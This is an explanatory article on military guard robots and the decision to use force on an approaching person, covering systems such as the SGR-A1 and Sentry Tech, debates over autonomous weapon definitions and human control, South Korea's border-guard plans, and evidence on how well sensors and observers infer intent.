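# Military guard robots and the decision to use force on an approaching person

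## The guard's decision when someone approaches

A guard robot, or sentry robot, is an armed machine that watches an area and can use force on people who enter it. Some are fixed to a tower or fence line, and others patrol. The best-known examples, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, come from South Korea. Like a human sentry, a guard robot has little information about the people who approach it, and its sensors and software must turn that information into an action: warn, wait, incapacitate the person (make them unable to attack, with or without killing them), kill, or refer the decision to a human. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and engineers have argued over how large a part, if any, a machine should have in that decision.

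Suppose a person walks towards a guarded post at night. The guard calls out a challenge and gets no answer, and the person keeps coming, carrying something the guard cannot identify. This may be an attacker with a rifle or a bomb. It may also be a defector who is carrying a rifle he means to hand over, and who keeps quiet because his own comrades would shoot him if they heard him. A farmer crossing his land with a hoe would look much the same, and he may not answer if he speaks another language. The person could also be a soldier from the guard's own side, returning from patrol with a dead radio and no idea of that night's password. Or it could be a child who does not understand the challenge, or a deaf person who cannot hear it.

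### From detection to account

Between the first movement in the dark and the end of the affair lie seven steps.

1. Detect: a sensor, or a pair of eyes, registers something moving towards the post.
2. Identify: the guard establishes that it is a person and not a deer, and as far as possible what sort of person, carrying what.
3. Infer intent: the guard estimates whether the person means to attack.
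4. Warn: the guard calls out, switches on a light or fires a shot into the air.
5. Choose a level of force: none, a less-lethal weapon (one meant to stop a person with a low, but not zero, risk of death), or lethal fire.
6. Engage or hold fire.
7. Account for the result: someone finds out what happened and answers for it.

The third step is the hardest because a guard cannot see hostile intent, a person's purpose to attack, and can only infer it from what is visible. Under one standard for American soldiers, based on police rules for shooting, they ask whether a person has the ability and the opportunity to inflict harm. In the night approach, the ability depends on what the unidentified object is, and the opportunity grows with every step. Someone who has both may still not intend to attack. The defector, for example, has a working rifle and, by the time he reaches the wire, a clear shot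 at the guard.

A robot can detect and identify people correctly and still misinterpret what they are doing. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical police drone that searches an abandoned building after a report of trespassers. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man and stuns her with a Taser, but the two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. People make this kind of mistake too, and the paper cites two real cases. In Sweden, three police officers shot and killed a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. In the United States, an officer opened fire on a man with autism, believing the man was holding his therapist hostage.

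A warning gives a harmless person a fair chance to stop. It also provides evidence for the inference, since most people who hear a challenge react in some way. In practice, the guard therefore repeats the third and fourth steps until the person stops or the guard acts. But silence is evidence of hostility only if the person heard and understood the challenge, and the guard does not know whether the child or the deaf person did.

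### Two mistakes, and why caution does not cure both

The guard can make a false alarm, which means treating a harmless person as an attacker, or a miss, which means treating an attacker as harmless. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, wrote that a soldier who misjudges a threat likewise either shoots somebody who posed none or gives up an advantage, which may let an enemy kill him or a comrade. American forces have experienced both errors. In October 1983 a truck bomb at the Marine barracks in Beirut killed 241 servicemen, and military writers have since cited the attack as their example of too little readiness to act. In Somalia a decade later, Specialist James Mowris killed a civilian and was convicted of negligent homicide. The court-martial panel that sentenced him added that the army had not clearly stated its rules of engagement, the orders on when to fire, to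 its soldiers.

Without better evidence, making one of these mistakes less likely makes the other more likely. Suppose the guard could rank everyone who approaches the post by how threatening they look. Most attackers would be near one end and most farmers and children near the other, but the groups would overlap in the middle, where an attacker dressed as a farmer looks almost as threatening as a farmer carrying a long-handled hoe. The guard has to draw a line somewhere and use force on everyone beyond it, which in this case means either letting the attacker through or killing the farmer. The right place for the line depends on how many of the people who approach are attackers and how bad each mistake would be, so finding it requires a calculation of probabilities.

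A guard can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed attackers, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Waiting often provides better evidence for telling attackers from harmless people, because the figure comes into the light, but it also lets an attacker bring a bomb closer. A milder response makes a false alarm less harmful but is less certain to stop an attacker.

A human sentry sets the threshold for using force anew each night and might be unable to say afterwards what it was. A guard robot's threshold is already in its software before anyone approaches, either as an explicit number or as a by-product of how the developers trained the system.

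### Not a trolley problem

Discussions of machines and killing often begin with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit one group of people unless someone diverts it towards another. A person approaching a guard at night poses a different kind of problem. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, show the difference by changing the trolley case in small steps.

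In the first version of the trolley case, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and a bystander at the junction can switch it towards some workmen. The bystander knows what each choice will lead to but has no good option. In a later version, the bystander stands at a distance with a gun, sees a villainess pulling the lever to send the trolley at the workmen, and shoots her. But the switch has rusted solid, so she could never have moved it, and the shot injures her for nothing. The right choice this time was to hold fire, but the bystander had no way of knowing that.

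The guard is in the position of that second bystander. If the guard knew the figure was a farmer, deciding what to do would require no moral theory, and if it knew the figure was a bomber about to strike, the decision would require little. In another version of the case, which is even closer to the guard's situation, the villainess stands ready at the lever but is at that moment giving up her evil intentions. Intent can change from one step to the next, so the guard may be looking for a fact that is not yet fixed. The attacker may lose his nerve, or the frightened defector may raise his rifle.

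Englert and colleagues point out that in these versions a human fails just as a robot does. This counts against a quick argument for human control, because being human does not give the person at the trigger the missing fact. It also counts against the hope that a good moral code would make the machine safe, since a program that ranks outcomes flawlessly still has to estimate which outcome will occur. Values still matter, because someone has to decide how much danger to a stranger is acceptable for how much safety at the post, and the trolley literature offers some help with that decision.

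### Where the human stands

A human can take part in any of the seven steps. An operator may watch the camera picture and identify the person, speak the warning through a loudspeaker, or press the button that fires. With a human in the loop, a human must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the machine may use force by itself while a human watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because he has fallen asleep or the cable has failed, the gun will not fire with a human in the loop but may fire with a human on the loop.

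An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same wording, and its definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes the Department's definition as its model of the common view. Under this definition, a guard robot with a human on the loop is an autonomous weapon system, but one with a human in the loop is not, no matter how much of the searching and sorting its software does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition and explains that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). The user of a fixed guard robot knows that it will strike somewhere within range of its gun, but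 not whom it will strike or when.

Lundgren and Wood recommend describing autonomy function by function rather than giving the whole machine a single label, which hides the differences between functions. They use the armed forces' own sequence of steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). They think a machine that tracks someone a human has already identified raises far fewer concerns than one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a human. In the night approach, an operator who receives a picture with a box drawn round the figure and the words "armed intruder" is formally in the loop, but the software has already done the first three steps, including the hard one. The military sequence also has no step for a warning, so it suits a missile battery better than a sentry post.

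Only humans can take the last step, which is to account for the result. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) argue that present robots are not moral agents. A robot does not care what happens to it, so blaming or punishing it has no effect. It is also unclear which robot to blame, because the machine may be one of many exact copies or may have received new software since the shooting. Investigators therefore have to trace the shot back to the people who designed, programmed and deployed the machine. Some philosophers doubt that this always leads to someone who can fairly be blamed, and they call this problem the responsibility gap.

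### A definition still in dispute

Not everyone accepts the common definition of an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood adopt a version of it as a starting point but complain that it is very broad, since it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Under that definition, a gun that fired unaided at anything warm and moving would not be autonomous. The disagreement comes partly from the word itself. Arkin (2017), in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, notes that to a philosopher autonomy involves moral agency and free will. Engineers usually mean only that the machine carries out a task with nobody directing it at that moment.

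Governments have argued mostly about the word "lethal", in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and other states had seen no need for "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records their argument that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy things. The text the group adopted in September 2026 still covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

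Applying this to guard robots is partly guesswork. The chair said the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to an unofficial automatic transcript on a United Nations website. On that reading, a guard robot with a switch for automatic fire would seem to count even if its makers meant a human to approve every shot. A robot armed only with a Taser is a doubtful case, since Tasers can kill but seldom do. It would clearly meet the definition preferred by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which depends only on whether sensor inputs, rather than an immediate human command, trigger the force (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The coalition's director told Reuters that states had diluted the September text in its last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). The text is not binding, and in November the treaty's review conference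 gave the experts two more years of work, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states also narrowed the scope of the adopted text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This matters for guard robots because guards also work outside armed conflict, at prisons, pipelines and quiet borders.

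Parties to an armed conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, and may direct attacks only at combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Combatants are also protected from attack once they are hors de combat, meaning they have surrendered, been captured, or can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness. This protection would cover the defector if the guard could recognise what he was doing.

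Policing rules are stricter than the rules of war. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarizes them as permitting force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion. A soldier at war may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no threat at that moment, but a police officer may not shoot someone who poses no threat, so firing on the same person at the same distance could be lawful at one post and unlawful at another.

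## Armed guard machines in service and how much they decide

### The SGR-A1, step by step

South Korea developed the SGR-A1 guard robot for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the fortified strip about 250 kilometres long that separates it from North Korea. The government began funding the project in 2003, and by 2006 Samsung Techwin, a defence subsidiary of Samsung, and Korea University had developed prototypes. The robot is stationary, weighs 117 kilograms and costs about $200,000. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), tests in the DMZ reportedly began in 2010 and several units later went into service. The number of units is secret.

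The robot's cameras, heat detectors and motion detectors pick up an approaching person at three to four kilometres by day and about half that at night. Pattern-recognition software then picks out the target, and a laser rangefinder helps to track it. A human sentry would next try to work out what the person wants, but the robot does almost none of this because Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy.

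The robot then issues a spoken challenge, and voice-recognition software checks the reply for an access code. If the person does not give the right code within a short time, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use live ammunition. It is unclear what determines which response it uses. Its light machine gun can hit a person up to 800 metres away. The software can reportedly also recognise signs of surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands. An operator can override the machine and talk to the person through its microphone and loudspeaker. A recorder keeps up to 60 days of video, which would help anyone investigating why the gun had fired.

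The access code is meant to separate the guard's own side from everyone else. It shows whether a person knows a password, which is a poor guide to whether he means to attack. A defector who stays silent would fail, as would a returning soldier who gives last night's password, but an attacker who had learned the code would pass.

Velez-Green defends the assumption that everyone is an enemy. He argues that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that anyone who gets within range of the gun can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant, and that most North Korean refugees travel through China instead. He accepts that the same programming would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where few of the people who cross are a military threat. Even if the assumption is right about most strangers in the DMZ, it may be wrong about a particular person. Some defectors do come straight across the Korean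 border, including a man who reached the South along the east coast in early 2021. South Korean soldiers also work inside the zone. UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades* reports that a mine explosion injured three of them in September 2026 while they were clearing a route for an inspection.

### Whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself

The best-known evidence that Samsung's guard robot can fire on its own is a 2008 report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. According to the report, either a soldier fires the gun manually or the robot fires it "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Velez-Green adds that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations have described the gun in the same way. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that a human, not the robot, should make the final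 decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot is able to make that decision.

That inference is weak, because an engineer might say the same thing to explain why his team left out automatic fire. The news reports may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since journalists often rely on the same few documents and on one another.

Samsung has twice denied that its guard robots can fire automatically. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Samsung had a motive to say this whether or not it was true. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban, said that South Korea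 had received a lot of bad press about killer robots on its border. Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode. This motive makes the denials less convincing, but it is not evidence that the mode exists.

Both sides could be right about different machines, since the 2008 report may describe a prototype or a design option that Samsung later removed or locked. Velez-Green believes that such guns deter war and would have liked this one to be autonomous, but he concludes that "we cannot be sure" that it is.

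It is unclear what kind of key Samsung meant. If the key physically breaks the firing circuit, the gun cannot shoot until someone turns it. If it is a software setting, an update or a change of orders could remove the human from the decision with no visible change to the gun. The type of key also affects whether the SGR-A1 would count as an autonomous weapon system under the UN chair's test.

If the automatic mode exists, a supervisor could shut the gun down remotely or with a switch on the machine. Velez-Green concedes that the shutdown would probably come too late for the first people the gun wrongly shot.

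### The Super aEgis II and Israel's Sentry Tech

DoDAAM, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, is more open about automatic fire. It unveiled the gun turret in December 2010. The turret uses thermal imaging to lock on to a person or vehicle up to three kilometres away, and it gives a spoken warning before it fires. It can fire automatically, but the company reports that all its customers have set it to require human confirmation. Those customers include operators of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and the turret has also been tested in the DMZ.

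Buyers therefore chose to keep a human operator when they could have had a gun that didn't need one, presumably because they feared it would shoot the wrong person. But the only evidence of their choice is the company's word, and the company has an interest in appearing responsible. Human confirmation is also a setting, which makes it easier to remove than if it were built into the design. A customer who asked for it in peacetime might drop it during an attack, when operators are overloaded and people near the gun are most likely to be running in all directions.

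Israel has far more experience of shooting people with such guns. Its army began installing Sentry Tech, which it calls Roah-Yora ("Sees-Fires"), along the Gaza border fence in 2007 and completed the system in 2008. Small armoured towers stand a few hundred metres apart, each with a heavy machine gun under a protective cover. Cameras, ground sensors, radar and drones send information to a single soldier in an operations room, who controls the weapon over a fibre-optic cable. The guns cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. The software can find a target and keep the gun aimed at it, but a human has to fire it.

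Operators have used Sentry Tech to shoot dozens of people. The first reported killing was in December 2008, during Israel's Operation Cast Lead in Gaza. Israeli sources describe the procedure for authorising a kill as complex, though it can take less than two minutes. They also say that operators mostly fire warning shots, if they fire at all, because people often retreat as soon as the cover opens. These claims come from the side that owns the guns. If they are right, the opening cover can warn people who don't share a language with the operators, but only if they are looking at the tower.

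Sentry Tech is thus a weapon with a human in the loop, but it has still been fired often. It also failed to stop the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas fighters broke through the fence in many places despite the guns and sensors along it.

An army can prepare for a lost connection between gun and operator by building spare connections or returning soldiers to guard the fence. It can also let the gun fire by itself when it loses contact, but the machine would then decide alone during an attack, when the people in front of it are hardest to tell apart. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, sees a similar weakness in South Korea's plans, because the more a military relies on one network, the more likely a strike on a single hub is to paralyse the whole system.

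### South Korea's plan for 2040

South Korea plans to guard most of its land border with far fewer troops. On 7 April 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said the number at front-line guard posts would fall from about 22,000 to about 6,000. The rest would move to rear bases and go forward in emergencies (Yun, 2026, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*). AI surveillance would make up for some of the missing soldiers. After critics warned of a gap in border defences, Ahn wrote on Facebook that 6,000 was a goal for around 2040, which the ministry would approach in stages and review along the way, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported.

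The main reason is a shortage of young men. South Korea's active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and the number of men eligible for conscription could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the American forces. Ahn has said that it is no longer physically possible to line the fence with troops.

The plan has several dates:

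- On 1 October 2027 the first units that do nothing but guard the border will start work in the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions, as Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports. GOP stands for general outpost, the line of guard posts just south of the DMZ.
- By 2028 the army wants to finish upgrading the surveillance system on the fence.
- By 2033 it wants an AI system for managing guard operations.
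- By 2040 the number of guards should reach about 6,000.

The first technical deadline is already in doubt. In November 2026 lawmakers in the National Assembly cut the 2027 budget for the fence upgrade by about 90 percent, to 5.1 billion won, according to *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’* (전, 2026). The headline describes the project as practically at a standstill. The ministry is also short of computing power. In April it had only about 1 percent of the graphics processors it needed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*.

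Much of the plan is about surveillance, but the army told parliament in October that it would also add explosive drones and fixed, remote-controlled guns, according to 오 (2026), in *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다… 경계병력 2만2000명→6000명*. A guard post that South Korea demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North, and is now rebuilding, shows what this may look like. It will be a tower with radar, cameras and laser sensors, and no soldiers will live there in peacetime. If the sensors detect enemy movement, the post is to respond with remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*, which gives 2029 as the completion date. At present, when soldiers cross the border line, South Korean troops respond with loudspeaker warnings and warning shots.

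The word "remote-controlled" implies that a human will fire these guns. *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, also says that people will still make the most important decisions, but it cites no official rule. It is unclear who would have the authority to order a shot, how many guns one operator would control and whether the operator would see more than the software's alert.

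A wrong decision on this border could also do more harm than one at an ordinary guard post. Choi warns that AI errors could cause an unintended escalation between the two Koreas, and that faster decisions leave the two sides less time to talk. South Korea's army chief, Kim Kyu-ha, wants robots and drones to take over dangerous missions in the DMZ, but he has warned that one could stray across the line and set off an incident, according to The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*.

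### An alarm every four and a half minutes

The electronic fence that the army now wants to upgrade gives some idea of how many alarms the operators will have to handle. *대북경계 근본적 한계?* (신) reports figures that the opposition lawmaker Lee Chae-ik obtained from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and published in February 2021. They include an army analysis from May 2020, which found that an alarm went off at a single post every four and a half minutes on average. A whole division had about 19 real call-outs a month.

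That rate is 320 alarms a day, or about 9,600 a month. Even if a division had only one such post, fewer than one alarm in 500 would lead to a call-out, and a call-out does not prove that anyone was there. Birds and wind cause many of the alarms, according to 양 in *전방 과학화시스템 여전히 불량*. Lee said guards had come to assume that an alarm was a malfunction, so they failed to follow it up properly.

The system also missed people. The military originally required the fence sensors to detect 99 percent of intrusions, but lowered the requirement to 90 percent when the sensors detected only that share in tests. The man who defected along the east coast in 2021 appeared on surveillance equipment ten times, and the guards missed him eight times. Some of the cameras were past their service life and no longer worked well enough for guards to keep watch effectively at night.

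The fence produced a great many false alarms and also missed people. The argument for the upgrade is that better sensors could reduce both errors. These figures describe the older equipment, and newer software may do much better. Choi notes that AI already analyses surveillance footage at the 22nd Division. But when the army introduced AI surveillance there in 2021, a military official told 양 that no officer on site understood what the equipment was or how it worked. According to Spider's Web, the new systems may still confuse animals with people and work less well in rain and fog.

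A false alarm on the existing fence wastes a soldier's time. If the same signal went to a gun that could fire by itself, each false alarm could lead to a shot at whatever triggered the sensor, which could be a farmer or a defector as easily as a deer. If an operator decides whether to fire, the danger depends on how carefully that person checks each alarm after hundreds of false ones.

### Automatic guns against drones

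Automatic fire has met less opposition when the target is a machine. In May 2025, Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that uses radar and AI to shoot down Shahed attack drones. It reportedly destroyed its first Shahed without human input. The US Department of Defense tested a comparable anti-drone gun, the Bullfrog, in 2024. Deciding when to fire is much easier for these guns than for a guard robot. A Shahed has no intentions that could change, it cannot surrender, and a mistaken shot usually just wastes ammunition, unless the gun has mistaken an aircraft with people on board for a drone. The same combination of camera, software and machine gun could be pointed at people, but success against drones would be weak evidence of how well it could tell an attacker from a farmer.

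| System | Place | Who authorises fire | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Korean DMZ | A human, according to Samsung; the 2008 report describes an automatic mode as well | Weak: the accounts conflict, and the number in service is secret |
| Super aEgis II | United Arab Emirates, Qatar; tests in the DMZ | A human, as customers have set it up; automatic fire is possible | Moderate on the capability; only the maker's word on the settings |
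| Sentry Tech | Gaza border fence | A soldier in an operations room | Good on human control and on its use against people; Israeli sources only on restraint |
| Rebuilt guard post | Korean DMZ, due in 2029 | Apparently a remote operator | Weak: a plan, with no detailed rule on who may order fire |
| Sky Sentinel | Ukraine, against drones | Reportedly no human for each shot | Limited: reports of its first successes |

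## What sensors can and cannot tell about a person's intentions

### Four questions in one

Deciding whether an approaching figure is a threat requires answering four questions, and a sensor that works well for one may be useless for another.

1. Is it a person?
2. Is the person armed?
3. What is the person's status: soldier, civilian, or someone who is surrendering?
4. What does the person intend to do?

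A guard robot can often pick out a person from a few seconds of heat-camera video, because people have a distinctive shape, temperature and way of moving. To tell whether the person is armed, it needs a clear view of what they are carrying and some information about what the object is for. A uniform helps show whether the person is a friendly soldier, an enemy soldier or a civilian, but the robot also needs facts that are not in the picture, such as whose patrols are out that night. Judging intent also requires knowing why the person has come, which no camera can record. A raised rifle is strong but not conclusive evidence of an intention to shoot, and by the time the robot detects it there may be no time left to act.

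A near miss in Afghanistan, described in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010), shows that observers can correctly detect people and still misjudge who they are. In August 2007, the crew of an American Reaper drone saw four men on a hilltop at two in the morning. The hill was a good place to ambush an American raiding party due a few hours later, and no friendly troops had reported being there. The crew took the men for insurgents and began the ten-minute sequence for launching a missile. Then their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and did not believe they would exercise. Commanders on the ground checked with their units again and found that the men were American soldiers.

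The drone's camera had worked well, but the crew lacked an accurate report of where their own side was. The push-ups gave Sullivan a reason to ask people who might know who the men were, though they did not prove it. He had ten minutes to ask, much longer than a guard has when watching someone fifty metres from the wire. The story is also only weak evidence that humans are better at this than machines, since everyone in the room had at first agreed on the wrong answer.

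### How cues add up to a threat estimate

A guard has to estimate intent from cues such as where a person is and how fast he is moving. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes how software might do this. Its authors work for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute. The paper explains which existing techniques could make its three scenarios possible, but the scenarios are invented, so they don't show how well such a system would work.

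In one scenario, an airborne sensor watches several square kilometres around a military camp. People and vehicles are so small in its images that the software finds them by their movement and can only roughly classify them by size. It joins successive sightings of each object into a track, then checks whether the track enters a forbidden zone and whether it differs from the usual movements in the area, called the "pattern of life". The threat estimate depends most on the number of objects, their speed and their direction.

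The software flags a group approaching the camp's inner perimeter. It gives the label "people" a high confidence score, but it scores playing and running about the same, with digging a little lower. An officer points a closer camera at the group and sees children playing, and the system recommends asking the local police to lead them away. Meanwhile, a truck has turned towards the camp. The camera shows armed people on board, so the system recommends stronger measures.

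From the air, the children's game could have been someone burying a bomb. The truck is ambiguous as well, since allied soldiers rushing a wounded comrade to the camp would also be armed and driving fast. Every cue that a guard is likely to use has an innocent explanation of this kind:

| Cue | Why it suggests an attack | An innocent explanation for the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The person is inside a forbidden area | He is lost, or his field lies inside it |
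| Path | He is heading straight for the post | The only track runs past it, or he wants help |
| Speed | He is running | He is fleeing from someone else |
| Object carried | It is long and made of metal | It is a crutch or a farm tool |
| No response to a challenge | He is ignoring the order to stop | He is deaf, or the wind drowned out the loudspeaker |
| Flight after a challenge | He has something to hide | He is afraid of the gun |
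| Visible nerves | He is about to do something dangerous | He has noticed the gun |

A cue with an innocent explanation can still be useful evidence, depending on how much more often attackers show it than harmless people do. Suppose nine in ten attackers walk straight towards a post, but six in ten harmless people do too because of where the track runs. Walking straight is then only one and a half times as common among attackers, so it should change the guard's estimate of whether someone is an attacker very little. If only three in a hundred harmless people did so at another post, the same cue would be thirty times as common among attackers and would be strong evidence. The guard also needs to know how common attackers are in the first place.

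A system that treats cues as independent evidence when they tend to occur together will be far too confident in its conclusions. Suppose that a person's location, path and speed are each three times as common among attackers as among harmless people. If the three cues were independent within each group, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 27. But a farmer hurrying home before a storm along a track past the post shows all three for a single reason. If most harmless people who show one of the cues also show the others, and the same is true of attackers, the combined factor may be little more than three.

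Software that looks for unusual movement can also flag harmless people and miss attackers. A stranded motorist may do something nobody has done near the camp for months, while an attacker may behave like any other passer-by.

### What airports learned about reading behaviour

The United States has tried on a large scale to infer intent from behaviour. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) at airports. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost roughly $900 million. The officers watched the queues, usually with less than 30 seconds to observe each passenger, and gave points for each sign of stress, fear or deception. They questioned and searched passengers with enough points, and referred those who then collected more to the police.

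The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little basis for judging from people's behaviour whether they are being deceptive. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. In those studies, people watching for signs of deception were right 54 percent of the time, the same as or slightly better than chance. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Another found that liars tend to move their hands and feet less than usual, although most people expect them to fidget more.

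These studies were mostly about lying. GAO found little research on whether behaviour can reveal a plan to do harm, which is closer to what a guard needs to know. It cited a 2008 study that JASON, a group of scientific advisers, did for the Department of Defense. The study found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness can be used to infer what someone will do.

A study by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, seemed to show the opposite. It compared about 23,000 passengers whom officers picked out by their behaviour with about 72,000 picked at random. The behavioural method was between 4 and 52 times more likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. GAO found several faults in the study. The officers knew which passengers were in which group, so they may have searched the random group less thoroughly. Passengers in the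 behavioural group also began with more points, which made them more likely to be referred to the police and therefore to be arrested.

The study's measure of success is an even bigger problem for applying its findings to a guard robot. A passenger counted as high-risk if he had forged documents or a seriously prohibited item, or if the police arrested him. Many of the arrests were for outstanding warrants, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry. A man with a warrant has good reason to be nervous around police even if he has no plan to attack an aircraft.

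Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 also said that different officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, individual officers referred from 0 to 26 passengers for extra screening per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO tested. Some of that may reflect real differences between passengers, as TSA argued, but TSA could not supply the data to check.

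GAO also described a small study of a similar programme in another country. Security staff there were more likely to question passengers picked for their behaviour than passengers picked at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behaviour with people of similar appearance, and they concluded that the result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour. Software trained on decisions like these could learn to copy the profiling.

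DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding until it had better evidence, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis. TSA later reduced the funding anyway and shortened its list of signs to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) then checked all 178 sources that TSA cited in support of the new list. 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence, which supported eight of the signs and left the other 28 without valid support. GAO noted in a later report that TSA still had no data on whether the programme worked.

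Behaviour may still reveal something about intent, despite the lack of evidence. GAO's reviews concern human observers, and in 2013 it reported more promising results from asking unexpected questions and from using software to combine several signals, though the software was at an early stage. A guard post also differs from an airport queue because an attacker on foot usually has to come closer or bring out a weapon, and both are more informative than fidgeting. The airport findings apply most directly to a robot that looks for signs of nervousness. Anyone who walks up to a machine gun at night is likely to be frightened, and a defector may well be more frightened than a trained attacker.

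### A bag of crisps and a hidden pistol

It should be easier to tell whether a person is armed than what he intends, because a weapon is a physical object. American schools have begun using software to detect weapons, and their experience shows how it performs outside a laboratory. Baltimore County, Maryland, uses a system from the company Omnilert that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns.

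On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos, when Omnilert's gun detection software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, agreed that it resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert arrived at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department employee had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the empty bag.

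The company blamed the false alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, rather than to the bag itself. If the Inspector General is right, the software was reacting partly to posture, and almost any small object might have set it off.

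Omnilert's human reviewers thought they saw a gun. The school district's reviewers saw that there wasn't one, but the police came anyway. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, had described human verification as the safeguard. The inspector general's report suggests that the principal missed the cancellation message while enlarging the picture on a phone. A lawyer for the four students whom the police detained claims that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. He also says that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

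The students sued in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that, according to their complaint, the software gave the alert a 90 percent confidence rating. Their lawyer also says that one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem". Running would have been a natural reaction to armed police, but the officers might have taken it as a sign of guilt.

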